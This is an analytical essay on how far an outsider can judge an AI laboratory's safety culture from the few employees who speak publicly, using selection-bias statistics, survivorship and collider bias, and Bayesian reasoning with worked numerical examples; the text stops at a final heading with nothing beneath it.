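# Judging an AI Laboratory's Safety Culture from the Employees Who Choose to Speak

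## The inference problem and the people who speak

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organization treats hazards in daily work, as distinct from its written policies. At an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, a company that develops the most capable AI models, it shows in things like how long staff test a model before release and what happens to an engineer who asks for more time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish their safety policies, but outsiders cannot watch the daily work and learn about it mostly from a few employees who decided to talk.

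When several employees say that a laboratory is careless and thousands of their colleagues say nothing, what a reader can infer about the laboratory depends on why some spoke and others did not. A reader who concludes that the laboratory must be careless, because people who know it say so, is making an unstated guess about those reasons. So is a reader who concludes that the critics are a fringe, because almost everyone else has kept quiet and kept working.

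In statistics, the population is the whole group that a claim is about, here the current and former employees of one laboratory. A sample is the part of the population whose answers the outsider has. If a pollster picked 100 names at random from a staff of 5,000, and 30 of the 100 called the laboratory careless, the share among the whole staff would very probably lie within about nine points of 30%. That calculation is possible because random selection gives every employee the same chance of being picked. Employees who go to the press are a self-selected sample. They decide for themselves whether to speak, and their reasons may be tied to the opinions that the outsider wants to measure.

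Here, a "speaker" is a current or former employee, named or anonymous, whose account of the organization has reached the public. "Silent staff" are the current and former employees whose views have not reached the public, from those who are furious to those who love the job.

### What one witness can establish

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children "romantically or sensually". The source was an anonymous employee. Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it, according to *Anonymous Sources*, a page of cases compiled from the press by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an advocacy group for insiders at AI companies. One reliable witness can establish an existence claim, which is a claim that something happened at least once. It makes no difference how many other Meta employees had never heard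 of the document or thought that the company protected children well.

Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) reports that a safety official who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 called the internal culture "broken". Culture consists of shared habits, so this is a prevalence claim, a claim about how common a practice or opinion is. Assessing it requires a denominator, such as the total number of teams, as well as the number of teams where the culture is broken. The official may well be right, but colleagues' experience bears on that question, whereas it had no bearing on whether Meta's document existed.

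Claims about safety culture are nearly always about how common a behavior or attitude is, but most of the hard evidence for them shows only that it exists. Sometimes a single disclosure can show more than that. Meta's legal department, its engineers and its chief ethicist had all approved the chatbot document, so a leak by one person was evidence about how several departments worked. The right denominator can also be something other than the number of staff, such as the number of flagship model releases. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. There are few such releases, so eight people close to the testing could between them have seen most of it. They are not as well placed to describe what the rest of the company thinks about safety.

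### From an event to a reader

An outsider learns of a hazard from an employee only if the employee observes it, is troubled by it, is willing to speak, is legally and financially able to, finds an outlet, and gets noticed. People drop out at every stage, and there is no reason to expect them to drop out at random.

Most employees never see most of what happens at a lab. Technical staff made up 56% of Anthropic's workforce in 2026, down from 61% a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which draws on a study by the company. More than two in five employees therefore work in sales, finance, recruitment and other jobs at some distance from the models. Safety teams can be so small that a dispute inside one has very few first-hand witnesses. The Mission Alignment team that OpenAI dissolved in February 2026 had seven members, and former employees told the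 Washington Post that the safety organization at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two or three people for most of 2025.

Some employees who see an event judge it reasonable. They and other satisfied staff have no complaint to make, so they drop out of the group that might speak. Hiring affects how many such employees there are before any event occurs. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* (November 2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told investors the company turns down talented people who "don't fit our culture". The hiring policy alone does not show whether staff picked for their sense of public benefit would be quick to object to a shortcut or too ready to trust their leaders.

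Employees who are troubled may still be unwilling to tell a stranger. Some stay quiet out of loyalty or fear, or because they think publicity would do more harm than good. Others raised a concern internally and got a good answer. Most of the named whistleblowers whose cases AIWI documents went to managers or internal channels first and outside only later. When the internal channel works, there is no case to document, so the public record tends to omit a laboratory's successes in handling dissent. Fear has the opposite effect, because it can keep serious problems out of the record. A single anonymous source told The Information that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents, to find out who could have seen leaked material. Whether or not OpenAI ever caught anyone with it, employees who read that story have another reason to keep a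 serious concern private.

Law and money stop some employees who are willing to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI, risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. AIWI puts those shares at 85% of his family's net worth. Employees who are not citizens may also fear for their visas, which AIWI lists among the risks that existing law does not address. The sums at stake have since grown. After Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that 96% of the staff held equity worth more than $1 million. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* also reports a lower estimate from the research firm Sacra, that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested equity, which excludes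 shares they do not yet own. Both estimates come from models. Hill's chief executive said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what leaving could cost them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. His business trades such shares, and he was explaining departures rather than silence, but employees who expect to have to leave after complaining publicly face the same potential loss.

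This stage tends to remove the best-placed witnesses, because the earliest hires have seen the most and also own the most valuable options. But selling shares can free employees to speak, since those who have sold enough have less to lose in a dispute with the company than colleagues who haven't. OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*.

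Employees who are willing and able to speak also need an outlet. In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay about the company's advertising plans, and Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted his resignation letter on X. Few employees could place an essay in a national newspaper. Someone who wants to speak anonymously usually needs a journalist, and a journalist needs a story, preferably with documents. It is hard to make a story out of a slow decline in how carefully a team reviews its work, or out of a team that reviews its work properly, so even satisfied employees who would gladly say so mostly lack an outlet.

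The last stage is getting noticed, which is easier for senior employees. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) covered Hitzig and Sharma as part of a wave of "high-profile" departures over safety and ethics. A junior analyst who posts a similar letter may reach a few hundred people. Coverage can also attribute motives that the speaker did not state. Sharma did not say exactly why he was leaving, and the article includes two xAI co-founders in the same wave without giving their reasons.

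A reader can learn little from the final count of speakers by itself, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Two laboratories each have 5,000 employees, and the same worrying event happens at both.

| Still in the chain | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Observed the event | 500 | 500 |
| Were troubled by it | 200 | 50 |
| Were willing to speak | 40 | 40 |
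| Were legally and financially able | 20 | 20 |
| Found an outlet | 10 | 10 |
| Got noticed | 5 | 5 |

In Laboratory A, 40% of the witnesses were troubled, and 20% of those were willing to speak. In Laboratory B, only 10% were troubled, but 80% of those were willing to speak, perhaps because B treats its critics better. A newspaper reader sees five speakers from each laboratory, and would wrongly conclude that discontent was equally common in both if they took the number of speakers as a measure of it.

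### The known speakers

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has compiled the closest thing to a register of these people. With the organization Blueprint for Free Speech, it searched for whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies and found more than 70. By March 2026 it had published 22 of them, six with named speakers and 16 anonymous. The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and AIWI selected them from 30 it had tracked because it considered them relevant to AI safety.

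Only one of the six named cases, that of Kokotajlo and the signatories of "Right to Warn", centres on laboratories at the frontier of AI development. In "Right to Warn", current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for better protection of people who warn about AI risks. The other five cases concern large technology companies. Frances Haugen disclosed Facebook documents about the harms of its social-media products, Jack Poulson resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China, Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, and Shane Jones complained about violent and sexual output from a Microsoft image generator. Timnit Gebru's 2020 dispute with Google comes closest to the subject, since it was about her research on the risks of large language models. We may learn something from these cases about how companies treat critics, but they are poor evidence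 about daily work at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026.

The anonymous cases are closer to the subject, but the number of cases per company does not show how the companies' safety cultures compare. Each case in AIWI's list is a news story. Most rest on anywhere from one to more than 30 insiders, and one rests on over 250 interviews for a book. Some of the insiders never worked at a laboratory. The story about the use of xAI's chatbot Grok by DOGE, a US government cost-cutting body, came from nearly 20 people who knew about DOGE's operations. The only Anthropic case, a contract dispute with the Pentagon, rests on six people, including senior government officials. The list has seven cases for OpenAI, six for xAI, two for Meta and one for Anthropic, although AIWI's summary gives OpenAI six and xAI five. Two of the seven OpenAI stories directly concern the handling of hazards: the shortened testing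 and the end of the Mission Alignment team. Others deal with subpoenas to nonprofit critics or stalled plans for data centres.

AIWI adds another filter. It campaigns for stronger legal protection of whistleblowers, puts insiders in touch with lawyers, and asked readers to share the collection with people inside AI companies when it announced it. It worked from public sources, invited the speakers to review and endorse the case studies, and did not contact the companies. Many of the cases rest on reporting by established newspapers, and AIWI's approach does not make the facts in them false, but it does affect any total or percentage that AIWI computes from them. AIWI states that 100% of the named cases had an impact on the company, counting greater public scrutiny as an impact. A complaint that nobody noticed could hardly have entered a collection drawn from public sources, so a figure near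 100% was almost certain before anyone looked at the cases.

AIWI's claim that anonymous reporting is "far outpacing" public disclosure has a similar problem. AIWI compares 16 anonymous stories from twelve months with six named cases from nearly a decade, and it chose which stories and cases to include. Hitzig and Sharma both spoke under their own names in the last of those twelve months, but neither is among the six.

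### How many people could have spoken

Any estimate of how common a view is among employees needs a dated staff count, because both laboratories have been growing fast.

| Laboratory | Date | Employees | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | 940 | Investor prospectus |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | About 2,300 | Press report |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | Investor prospectus |
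| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 | Two unnamed people |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | About 4,500 | Press organization chart |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 (plan) | About 8,000 | Two unnamed people |

The first and third Anthropic figures are the most reliable, since Weinberg took them from the company's prospectus. The figure for the end of 2025 comes from Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). OpenAI's numbers are less reliable. Fortune (2026) repeated the March count and the year-end plan from the Financial Times, and Palazzolo (2026), in *OpenAI*, an organization chart for The Information, gave the same 4,500 in July. There is no public prospectus to check them against, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would not list its shares in 2026, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner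 var* (2026). OpenAI's headcount in late 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from 4,500 to 8,000, so ten speakers would be between 0.13% and 0.22% of its staff.

Growth also changes who could have been a witness. At most 43% of Anthropic's September 2026 staff could have been there on the last day of 2025, and at most 18% at the end of 2024. The silence of more than four-fifths of the present staff about an event in 2024 is therefore no evidence either way, because they had not yet joined. The headcount also excludes people who have since left, who are possible witnesses too and may have seen a great deal. For OpenAI, there is at least a minimum estimate of the number of former employees, because a post on the forum LessWrong, which AIWI cites, put the number bound by non-disparagement agreements at more than 500.

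## How self-selection distorts the picture

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are critical of its safety culture. Over a year, 5% of the critical employees and 0.5% of the others speak publicly. Outsiders then hear from 10 critical speakers and 4 favorable ones, so critics make up 71% of the speakers but only 20% of the staff. All 14 may be honest and accurate about what they saw. The gap arises only because critical employees were ten times as likely to speak.

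At another laboratory, 500 of the 1,000 employees are critical. Of these, 2% speak, compared with 0.8% of the others, so outsiders again hear from 10 critical speakers and 4 favorable ones. Even the split between critical and favorable speakers therefore does not show whether a fifth or half of the staff is critical.

### The speaking ratio

The speaking rate of a group is the share of it that speaks publicly in a given period. The speaking ratio is the speaking rate of critical staff divided by that of other staff. It is 10 at the laboratory with 200 critics and 2.5 at the one with 500. A simple rule connects the speakers to the staff, using odds, which here means the number of critical people divided by the number of others:

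odds among speakers = odds among staff × speaking ratio

If C critical employees speak at rate a and D others speak at rate b, there are aC critical speakers and bD others. The ratio of critical speakers to others is therefore C/D times a/b. If 10 critical employees and 4 others speak from a staff of 1,000, that ratio is 2.5. This could happen if 200 employees are critical and they speak at ten times the rate of the others, since 200/800 × 10 = 2.5. It could also happen if 500 are critical and they speak at 2.5 times the rate of the others, since 500/500 × 2.5 = 2.5.

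Many other laboratories of 1,000 people would produce the same 14 speakers.

| Critical staff | Critical staff who speak | Other staff who speak | Speaking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.44% | 22.5 |
| 200 | 5% | 0.5% | 10 |
| 500 | 2% | 0.8% | 2.5 |
| 714 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1 |
| 900 | 1.1% | 4% | 0.28 |

In the last row, critical employees are less likely to speak than their colleagues, perhaps because they fear retaliation, so the speakers make the laboratory look happier than it is. Self-selection alone is therefore not a reason to think that critics are over-represented. Anyone who discounts the critics for being self-selected has to argue that the speaking ratio is well above 1. That may often be true, since satisfied employees have little to tell a journalist, but critics with valuable shares have more to lose by talking.

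Having more speakers would not by itself correct the distortion. If both speaking rates doubled at the laboratory with 200 critics, 20 critical and 8 favorable employees would come forward, and critics would still be 71% of the speakers. The reader needs to know the ratio of the two speaking rates, which can't be worked out from the speakers' opinions. The economist James Heckman's selection model tries to correct for self-selection by using a factor that affects who speaks. Worst-case bounds don't require such a factor, but they give a wide range of answers.

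### How large the error gets

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, split the error of any sample average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here the error is the share of critics among speakers minus their share among all staff, and f is the share of staff who speak. Each employee gets one score for opinion (1 if critical, 0 if not) and another for speaking (1 if they speak, 0 if they stay silent). ρ is the correlation between the two scores across the whole staff. σ is the standard deviation of the opinion scores, which equals √(p(1 − p)) when a share p of the staff is critical.

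The formula is pure algebra, so it holds for any sample, however people came to be in it. Meng's one condition is that the recorded answers are true, which here means that any speaker the outsider counts as critical really is critical.

At the laboratory with 200 critics, f is 0.014, so the middle factor is about 8.4, and σ is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4. The error is 0.714 − 0.200 = 0.514, so the correlation is 0.514/(8.4 × 0.4), or about 0.15. At the laboratory with 500 critics, a correlation of 0.05 is enough to make 50% appear as 71%.

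Researchers usually call correlations of that size weak, but they cause a large error here because the middle factor grows as the share of speakers shrinks. A correlation of 0.15 is also stronger than it looks, because the correlation cannot get far from zero when 986 of 1,000 people have the same value for speaking. Under Meng's limits, it could not exceed 0.24 at this laboratory, a value it would reach if all 14 speakers were critical.

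Meng also calculates an effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would have the same average squared error. For the 14 speakers at the laboratory with 200 critics, it is about 0.6. An outsider who picked one employee at random and assumed that all staff agreed with that person would have a smaller average squared error than one who took the 14 speakers as typical. At the laboratory with 500 critics, the effective sample size for the 14 speakers is about five.

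The usual margin of error does not account for self-selection. If 10 of 14 speakers are critics, the standard polling formula gives 71%, plus or minus 24 points, and the true figure of 20% is far outside that range. With 28 speakers in the same proportions, the margin would shrink to 17 points around the same wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

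Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large election survey, he estimated the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support at about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, the answers of 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election had revealed the true vote, since a sample contains no data on the people outside it. There is no equivalent record of what a laboratory's staff think. A survey of all employees would come closest, although employees would still choose whether to respond.

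### Who is left to ask

Asking current staff instead of waiting for people to speak does not avoid the problem, because some people have already left. A famous example from wartime statistics shows why that matters. In the popular version, the US military planned to put armor where returning bombers had the most holes. The mathematician Abraham Wald told them to armor the engines instead, because planes hit there had not come back.

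In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for the best-known details of the story, and Wald's surviving memoranda contain no advice to the military. But the core of the story is accurate. W. Allen Wallis, a member of Wald's research group, later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald had assumed hits in combat fell evenly over the aircraft.

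*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of wartime memoranda, illustrates the reasoning with invented data. The returning planes have 50 hits from 20-millimeter cannon, of which 7, or 14%, are on the engines. Wald expected 24.8% based on the engines' exposed area. The share is lower because many planes hit in the engines did not return. On his assumptions, a plane survived such a hit only about 47% of the time.

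Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from only the members who got through some filter, such as resignation. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 staff, including 200 critics, and 30% of the critics and 10% of the others leave within a year. The 60 critics who leave are 43% of all leavers, and the 140 who stay are 16% of the remaining staff, though critics were 20% of the original staff. An outsider who interviewed only former employees would overstate the original discontent, and one who surveyed only current employees would understate it. Management could truthfully announce that the share of critics had fallen from 20% to 16%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

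Hiring replacements does not undo the effect. If 20% of the recruits are critical, and critics keep leaving at three times the rate of others, the critical share of the staff falls until it settles near 8%.

Departures can also skew the public record when opinion does not directly affect who speaks. Suppose 5% of leavers and 0.5% of stayers speak, whatever they think of the laboratory. About a third of the speakers will be critical, because most speakers are leavers and leavers are more likely than stayers to be critical.

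Whether 16% or 20% is the better figure depends on the question. Current employees matter most in judging how the laboratory treats hazards today, but the 140 who left should be included in the denominator when asking whether the staff who watched last year's release thought it careless. Wald could reason about the missing planes because he knew how many had set out. An outsider would similarly need to know how many employees had left and what they thought.

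Selection also happens before employees join. Suppose a third of qualified candidates would be critical of the laboratory, and they join at half the rate of other candidates. The odds rule applies here too, with a hiring ratio in place of the speaking ratio. The odds of being critical are 1 to 2 among candidates and half that, 1 to 4, among recruits, so 20% of recruits are critical.

A forum essay, *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, describes a hypothetical project with a 10% chance of causing human extinction and job candidates whose estimates of that risk vary at random. If the company hires only people who think the risk is acceptably low, its staff will sincerely believe in the project. Nearly all of them would reassure an outsider who asked, but their agreement would be better evidence of how the company hires than of how large the risk is.

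The essay describes the dismissal of dissenters as a coordination problem. An employee who objects alone is replaced by someone who complies, and the project goes ahead anyway, so objecting seems pointless unless colleagues join in. A few dismissals hardly change what the staff think, but they can change who speaks. If the laboratory with 200 critics fires 5 of them, critics still make up 19.6% of the staff. If the remaining critics then become half as likely to speak, about 5 speak instead of 10. Leaving aside anything the dismissed employees say, critics' share of the speakers drops from 71% to 55%.

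These mechanisms could operate, but the essay does not measure them. In a comment on it, someone who writes as an OpenAI employee calls selective hiring "very real". The commenter says that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, that those who care a great deal often leave under stress, and that firings over such worries are rare, with only one arguable case they know of. The comment begins "my guess", and its writer is also a self-selected speaker. If the guess is right, most of the filtering happens when people decline to join or resign, so counting dismissals would miss most of it.

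The essay also concedes that anyone who finds no sign of selective hiring can always suppose that it works by some more indirect route. An outsider who suspects selective hiring should therefore say what evidence would count against it, such as finding that people who turned down job offers held much the same views as those who accepted.

### Grievance and money among the speakers

Selection can also create a correlation between two unrelated traits. Suppose ear infections and throat infections are unrelated in the population. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* points out that they will be related among the patients of an ear, nose and throat clinic. A patient there who does not have an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, because the patient must have had some other reason to come.

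Attendance at the clinic is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Looking only at people who attended produces collider bias. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that this bias has an older name, Berkson's bias, when it arises in samples of hospital patients.

Public speaking can be a collider in the same way. Suppose that 20% of a laboratory's 1,000 employees have a grievance, that 20% are financially secure, and that the two traits are unrelated. Then 40 people have both traits, 160 have only a grievance, 160 have only financial security, and 640 have neither. Suppose also that having either trait, or both, raises the chance that someone speaks from 0.5% to 5%. Among the speakers, 20% of those with a grievance would be financially secure, compared with 71% of those without one. A reader might wrongly conclude that money makes people forgiving,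 or that complaints come from employees who missed out on the shares, even though the two traits are unrelated among the staff as a whole.

This result depends on how the two traits combine, as the table shows.

| How the traits combine | Neither speaks at | One trait speaks at | Both speak at | Secure, among aggrieved speakers | Secure, among other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.5% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 71% |
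| Each multiplies the rate by ten | 0.5% | 5% | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| Both are needed for most | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 71% | 33% |

When each trait multiplies the speaking rate by the same factor whether or not the other is present, the false relationship disappears. When most people need both a reason to complain and the means to survive the consequences, it reverses, and the aggrieved speakers look unusually rich. This reversal seems at least as plausible for employees who would forfeit shares by speaking, though the first row may be closer for people who have already left and sold theirs. It is therefore risky to infer how wealth affects opinion at a laboratory from the wealth of its critics.

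### When reluctant reviewers took part

Researchers cannot make laboratory employees talk to the press, but they can get people to review their employers. Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, in *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, began with 188,623 US reviews posted from 2013 to 2016 on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers from one to five stars. Some reviewers had volunteered, while others had posted because Glassdoor requires first-time visitors who have viewed three items to post something before seeing more.

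The volunteers gave more ratings at both extremes, with one star in 8.3% of their reviews and five stars in 30.9%, compared with 6.4% and 26.2% for the people who had hit the limit. The volunteers' average rating was only 0.035 stars higher after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other traits. Even so, the difference was enough to change how industries ranked. Consulting ranked above advertising and marketing in the prompted reviews and below it in the voluntary ones.

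The odds rule gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. The ratio of one-star reviewers to those who gave two, three or four stars was about 1.4 times as high among volunteers as among prompted reviewers. For five-star reviewers, it was about 1.3 times as high. These figures are much smaller than the 10 in the first example, but an anonymous review takes a few minutes and carries little risk. The prompted reviewers had themselves chosen to visit the site, so the comparison probably misses some of the selection. The sample also included only reviews of current employers, which leaves out anyone who had quit in anger.

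Marinescu and colleagues ran an experiment with 639 people on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, all of whom had a main job elsewhere. They randomly assigned each person to a group that could choose whether to review their main employer or to one that had to review it to get paid. Nobody in the compulsory group dropped out, so its ratings represent the views of all participants. The researchers also offered some participants a bonus of 5 or 15 cents on top of a 20-cent fee, appealed to others to help other workers, and gave the rest no added inducement.

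Without any inducement, 66.7% of the people given a choice agreed to review their employers. They gave an average of 3.45 stars, compared with 4.02 in the group required to write a review. (The paper's text gives the voluntary average as 2.30, but that figure appears to include every refusal as zero stars.) With a 15-cent bonus, participation rose to 83.9% and the gap fell from 0.57 stars to about 0.30, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. With a general appeal to help others, participation rose to 81.5% and the gap fell almost to zero.

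The pattern fits the idea that satisfied people need prompting to speak. But the experiment was small, and the gap without inducements is too large for selection alone to explain. Eighteen of the 54 people given a free choice declined, and they would have had to rate their employers an average of 5.17 stars out of five for the whole group to match the compulsory average. So either chance accounts for part of the gap, or having a choice changed how people rated. The appeal also lowered ratings in the compulsory group by about a third of a star, which partly explains why the gap was near zero when the appeal was used.

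Volunteers on MTurk leaned negative, while those on Glassdoor leaned toward both extremes. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that employers may encourage staff to post good reviews on Glassdoor, which employers could not do in the experiment. A laboratory could similarly lower the speaking ratio by asking contented employees to give interviews or post about their work. A reader who knows that speakers are unrepresentative therefore still doesn't know which way to correct. In a follow-up survey of 101 people, participants correctly said that employees with moderate experiences are the least likely to post a review, but one can't infer from this whether an employer's average is too high or too low.

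### When the speakers know more than their colleagues

Someone who knew that the speaking ratio was 10 could correct the first example by counting each favorable speaker ten times. That gives 10 critics against 40 others, or 20%, the same as the share of critics among the staff. One objection is that this method treats the speakers as a biased sample of staff opinion, when they may have spoken because they knew something that most of their colleagues did not. Reweighting would then discard what they know.

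The objection is right about many questions. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 employees test models before release, and 30 of those 40 are critical. Suppose also that 8 of the 10 critical speakers and 1 of the 4 favorable ones are testers. The staff-wide figure of 20% is then a poor guide to whether the laboratory tests its models carefully, because most of the opinions behind it come from people who have never watched a test. Meng makes the related point that a dataset can be of very high quality for one purpose and useless for another.

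Better information changes which group the outsider should ask about, but it does not remove self-selection. Among the 40 testers, 27% of the critics spoke and 10% of the others did, a speaking ratio of about 2.7. Critics are 89% of the testers who spoke and 75% of all testers. The speakers still exaggerate the share of critics, but by much less than in the staff-wide comparison, and the corrected figure of 75% is also alarming.

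The outsider also needs some reason, besides their criticism, to think that the speakers are better informed. An employee who is already uneasy may read more incident reports, and people who worry about AI may choose to work in testing. But a satisfied colleague may know of a safeguard that the critic never saw. The extra weight should therefore depend on what a speaker could have seen, which an outsider can often check from the person's job, dates of employment and any documents. Favorable speakers who were equally well placed should get the same extra weight.

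## How much one account, or ten, should change a judgment

Two readers can agree about what a speaker was in a position to see and still disagree about how far the account should change their minds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that a laboratory is careless, or odds of 1 to 3. Evidence that is six times as likely if the laboratory is careless as if it is not raises the odds to 6 to 3, or a 67% chance. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of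 1 and should leave the reader at 25%, however alarming it sounds.

To weigh a critical account, a reader needs to estimate how likely it is that such an account would reach them if the laboratory were careless, and how likely if it were careful. It is easy to forget the second estimate. A careless laboratory would very probably produce a public critic, but so would a careful one with a few thousand employees.

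### Counting critics

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 employees. If it is careful, an average of 2 criticize it publicly each year, and if it is careless, an average of 10 do. The whole difference could arise because the careless laboratory has 500 critics on its staff and the careful one has 100, with 2% of critics speaking publicly at each.

If employees decide independently of one another, the number of speakers roughly follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the probability of exactly k speakers is

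e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The probability that at least one critic speaks is about 0.86 at the careful laboratory and almost 1 at the careless one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a reader who learns only that somebody has criticized the laboratory should raise the probability that it is careless from 25% to about 28%.

The exact number of critics is much more informative.

| Critical speakers in the year | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Likelihood ratio for "careless" |
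|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 0.005% | 1/2,981 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 0.05% | 1/596 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 0.8% | 1/24 |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.8% | 1.05 |
| 7 | 0.3% | 9.0% | 26 |
| 10 | 0.004% | 12.5% | 3,276 |

Ten critics would raise the reader's probability that the laboratory is careless from 25% to 99.9%. Exactly one critic is strong evidence that the laboratory is careful, because a careless laboratory would almost certainly have produced more. Most of that evidence comes from the employees who did not speak, so its strength depends on the assumption about how many would have spoken if the laboratory were careless.

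The ratio in the last column equals 5^k × e^(−8). It is 1/2,981 for a year in which nobody speaks, and each additional critic multiplies it by five because critics are five times as common at a careless laboratory. The count therefore favors "careless" only when at least five critics speak.

The ratio depends on the length of the period and the size of the staff. One critic in the first month gives a ratio of about 2.6 in favor of "careless", because even a careless laboratory would produce less than one on average in that time. At a laboratory of 50 people with the same speaking rates, learning that at least one person had criticized it during the year would give a ratio of about 4. At a laboratory of 5,000, ten critics are exactly what a careful laboratory would produce on average, and the formula would favor "careful" by billions to one. That is more confidence than anyone should have,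 and it arises because the model treats the two speaking rates as known exactly.

The inference from ten critics is also only as reliable as the assumed rates of speaking out. Suppose people speak freely at the careful laboratory, so that 10% of its 100 critics go public each year instead of 2%. It then has ten public critics a year, the same number as the careless laboratory. The likelihood ratio for ten critics falls from 3,276 to 1, and the reader should stay at 25%. If fear also cut speaking at the careless laboratory to 0.2% of the staff, ten critics would favor "careful" by a factor of 3,276.

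### The rule that picked the evidence

The Monty Hall problem shows why readers need to ask how evidence was selected. A prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant chooses door 1, the host opens door 2 to show that there is no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to door 3. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) points out that the right choice depends on the rule the host was following.

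| Host's rule | Chance of revealing an empty room 2 if the prize is behind door 1 | Same chance if it is behind door 3 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open an empty room that the contestant did not pick | 1/2 | 1 | Switch |
| Always open door 2, whatever is there | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Open an empty room only if the contestant picked the prize | 1/2 | 0 | Stay |

(The halves assume that the host picks at random when he has two empty rooms to choose from.) The contestant sees the same empty room in every row, but the likelihood ratio for door 3 over door 1 is 2, 1 or 0, depending on the row.

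Many people mistakenly update on "room 2 is empty" instead of "the host showed me that room 2 is empty". *Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, explains that this shortcut is safe only if the message was equally likely to arrive in every situation in which it is true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, and only the second rule in the table satisfies it. The paper shows that the condition holds rather rarely. An employee's true statement that a safety review ran late could come from a careful or a careless laboratory, and we have little reason to expect it to reach the press equally often from both.

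Yudkowsky's other example is closer to a count of critics. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. If they had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever the results, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favors heads. If they report every head and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favors tails. Similarly, readers learn little from three complaints about a laboratory in a newspaper unless they know whether the paper heard from three employees or three hundred.

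Sometimes the selection process is itself evidence. *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (Kotzen, 2012) starts from the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net. If the holes in the net are too big to hold small fish, catching a large fish is no evidence that most fish in the pond are large. But suppose an assistant who knows the pond picks the net, and picks one with large holes only when most of the fish are large. Then a net with large holes is evidence that most of the fish are large, even before it goes into the water.

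Kotzen's solution is to treat the process that produced the evidence as one more piece of evidence. For each hypothesis, the reader multiplies the probability of the process by the probability of the evidence given that process, then compares the results.

Laboratories choose whether to use non-disparagement agreements, so their use is also evidence about safety culture. Suppose that 60% of careless laboratories and 20% of careful ones use them, and that they cut the number of public critics by four-fifths. The expected number of critics then falls from 10 to 2 at a careless laboratory with agreements, and from 2 to 0.4 at a careful one. If two critics speak at a laboratory with agreements, a reader who doesn't know about the agreements would use the original figures of 10 and 2 and find that the evidence favors "careful" by 119 to 1. A reader who knows about them would get a ratio of 5 from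 the two critics and 3 from the agreements, which multiply to 15 to 1 in favor of "careless".

Astronomers have a similar problem with objects too faint to detect. Mantz (2019) notes that a proper analysis needs a model of the unobserved part of the population. For a laboratory, that means an explicit assumption about the silent staff, even a rough one.

### What survives selection

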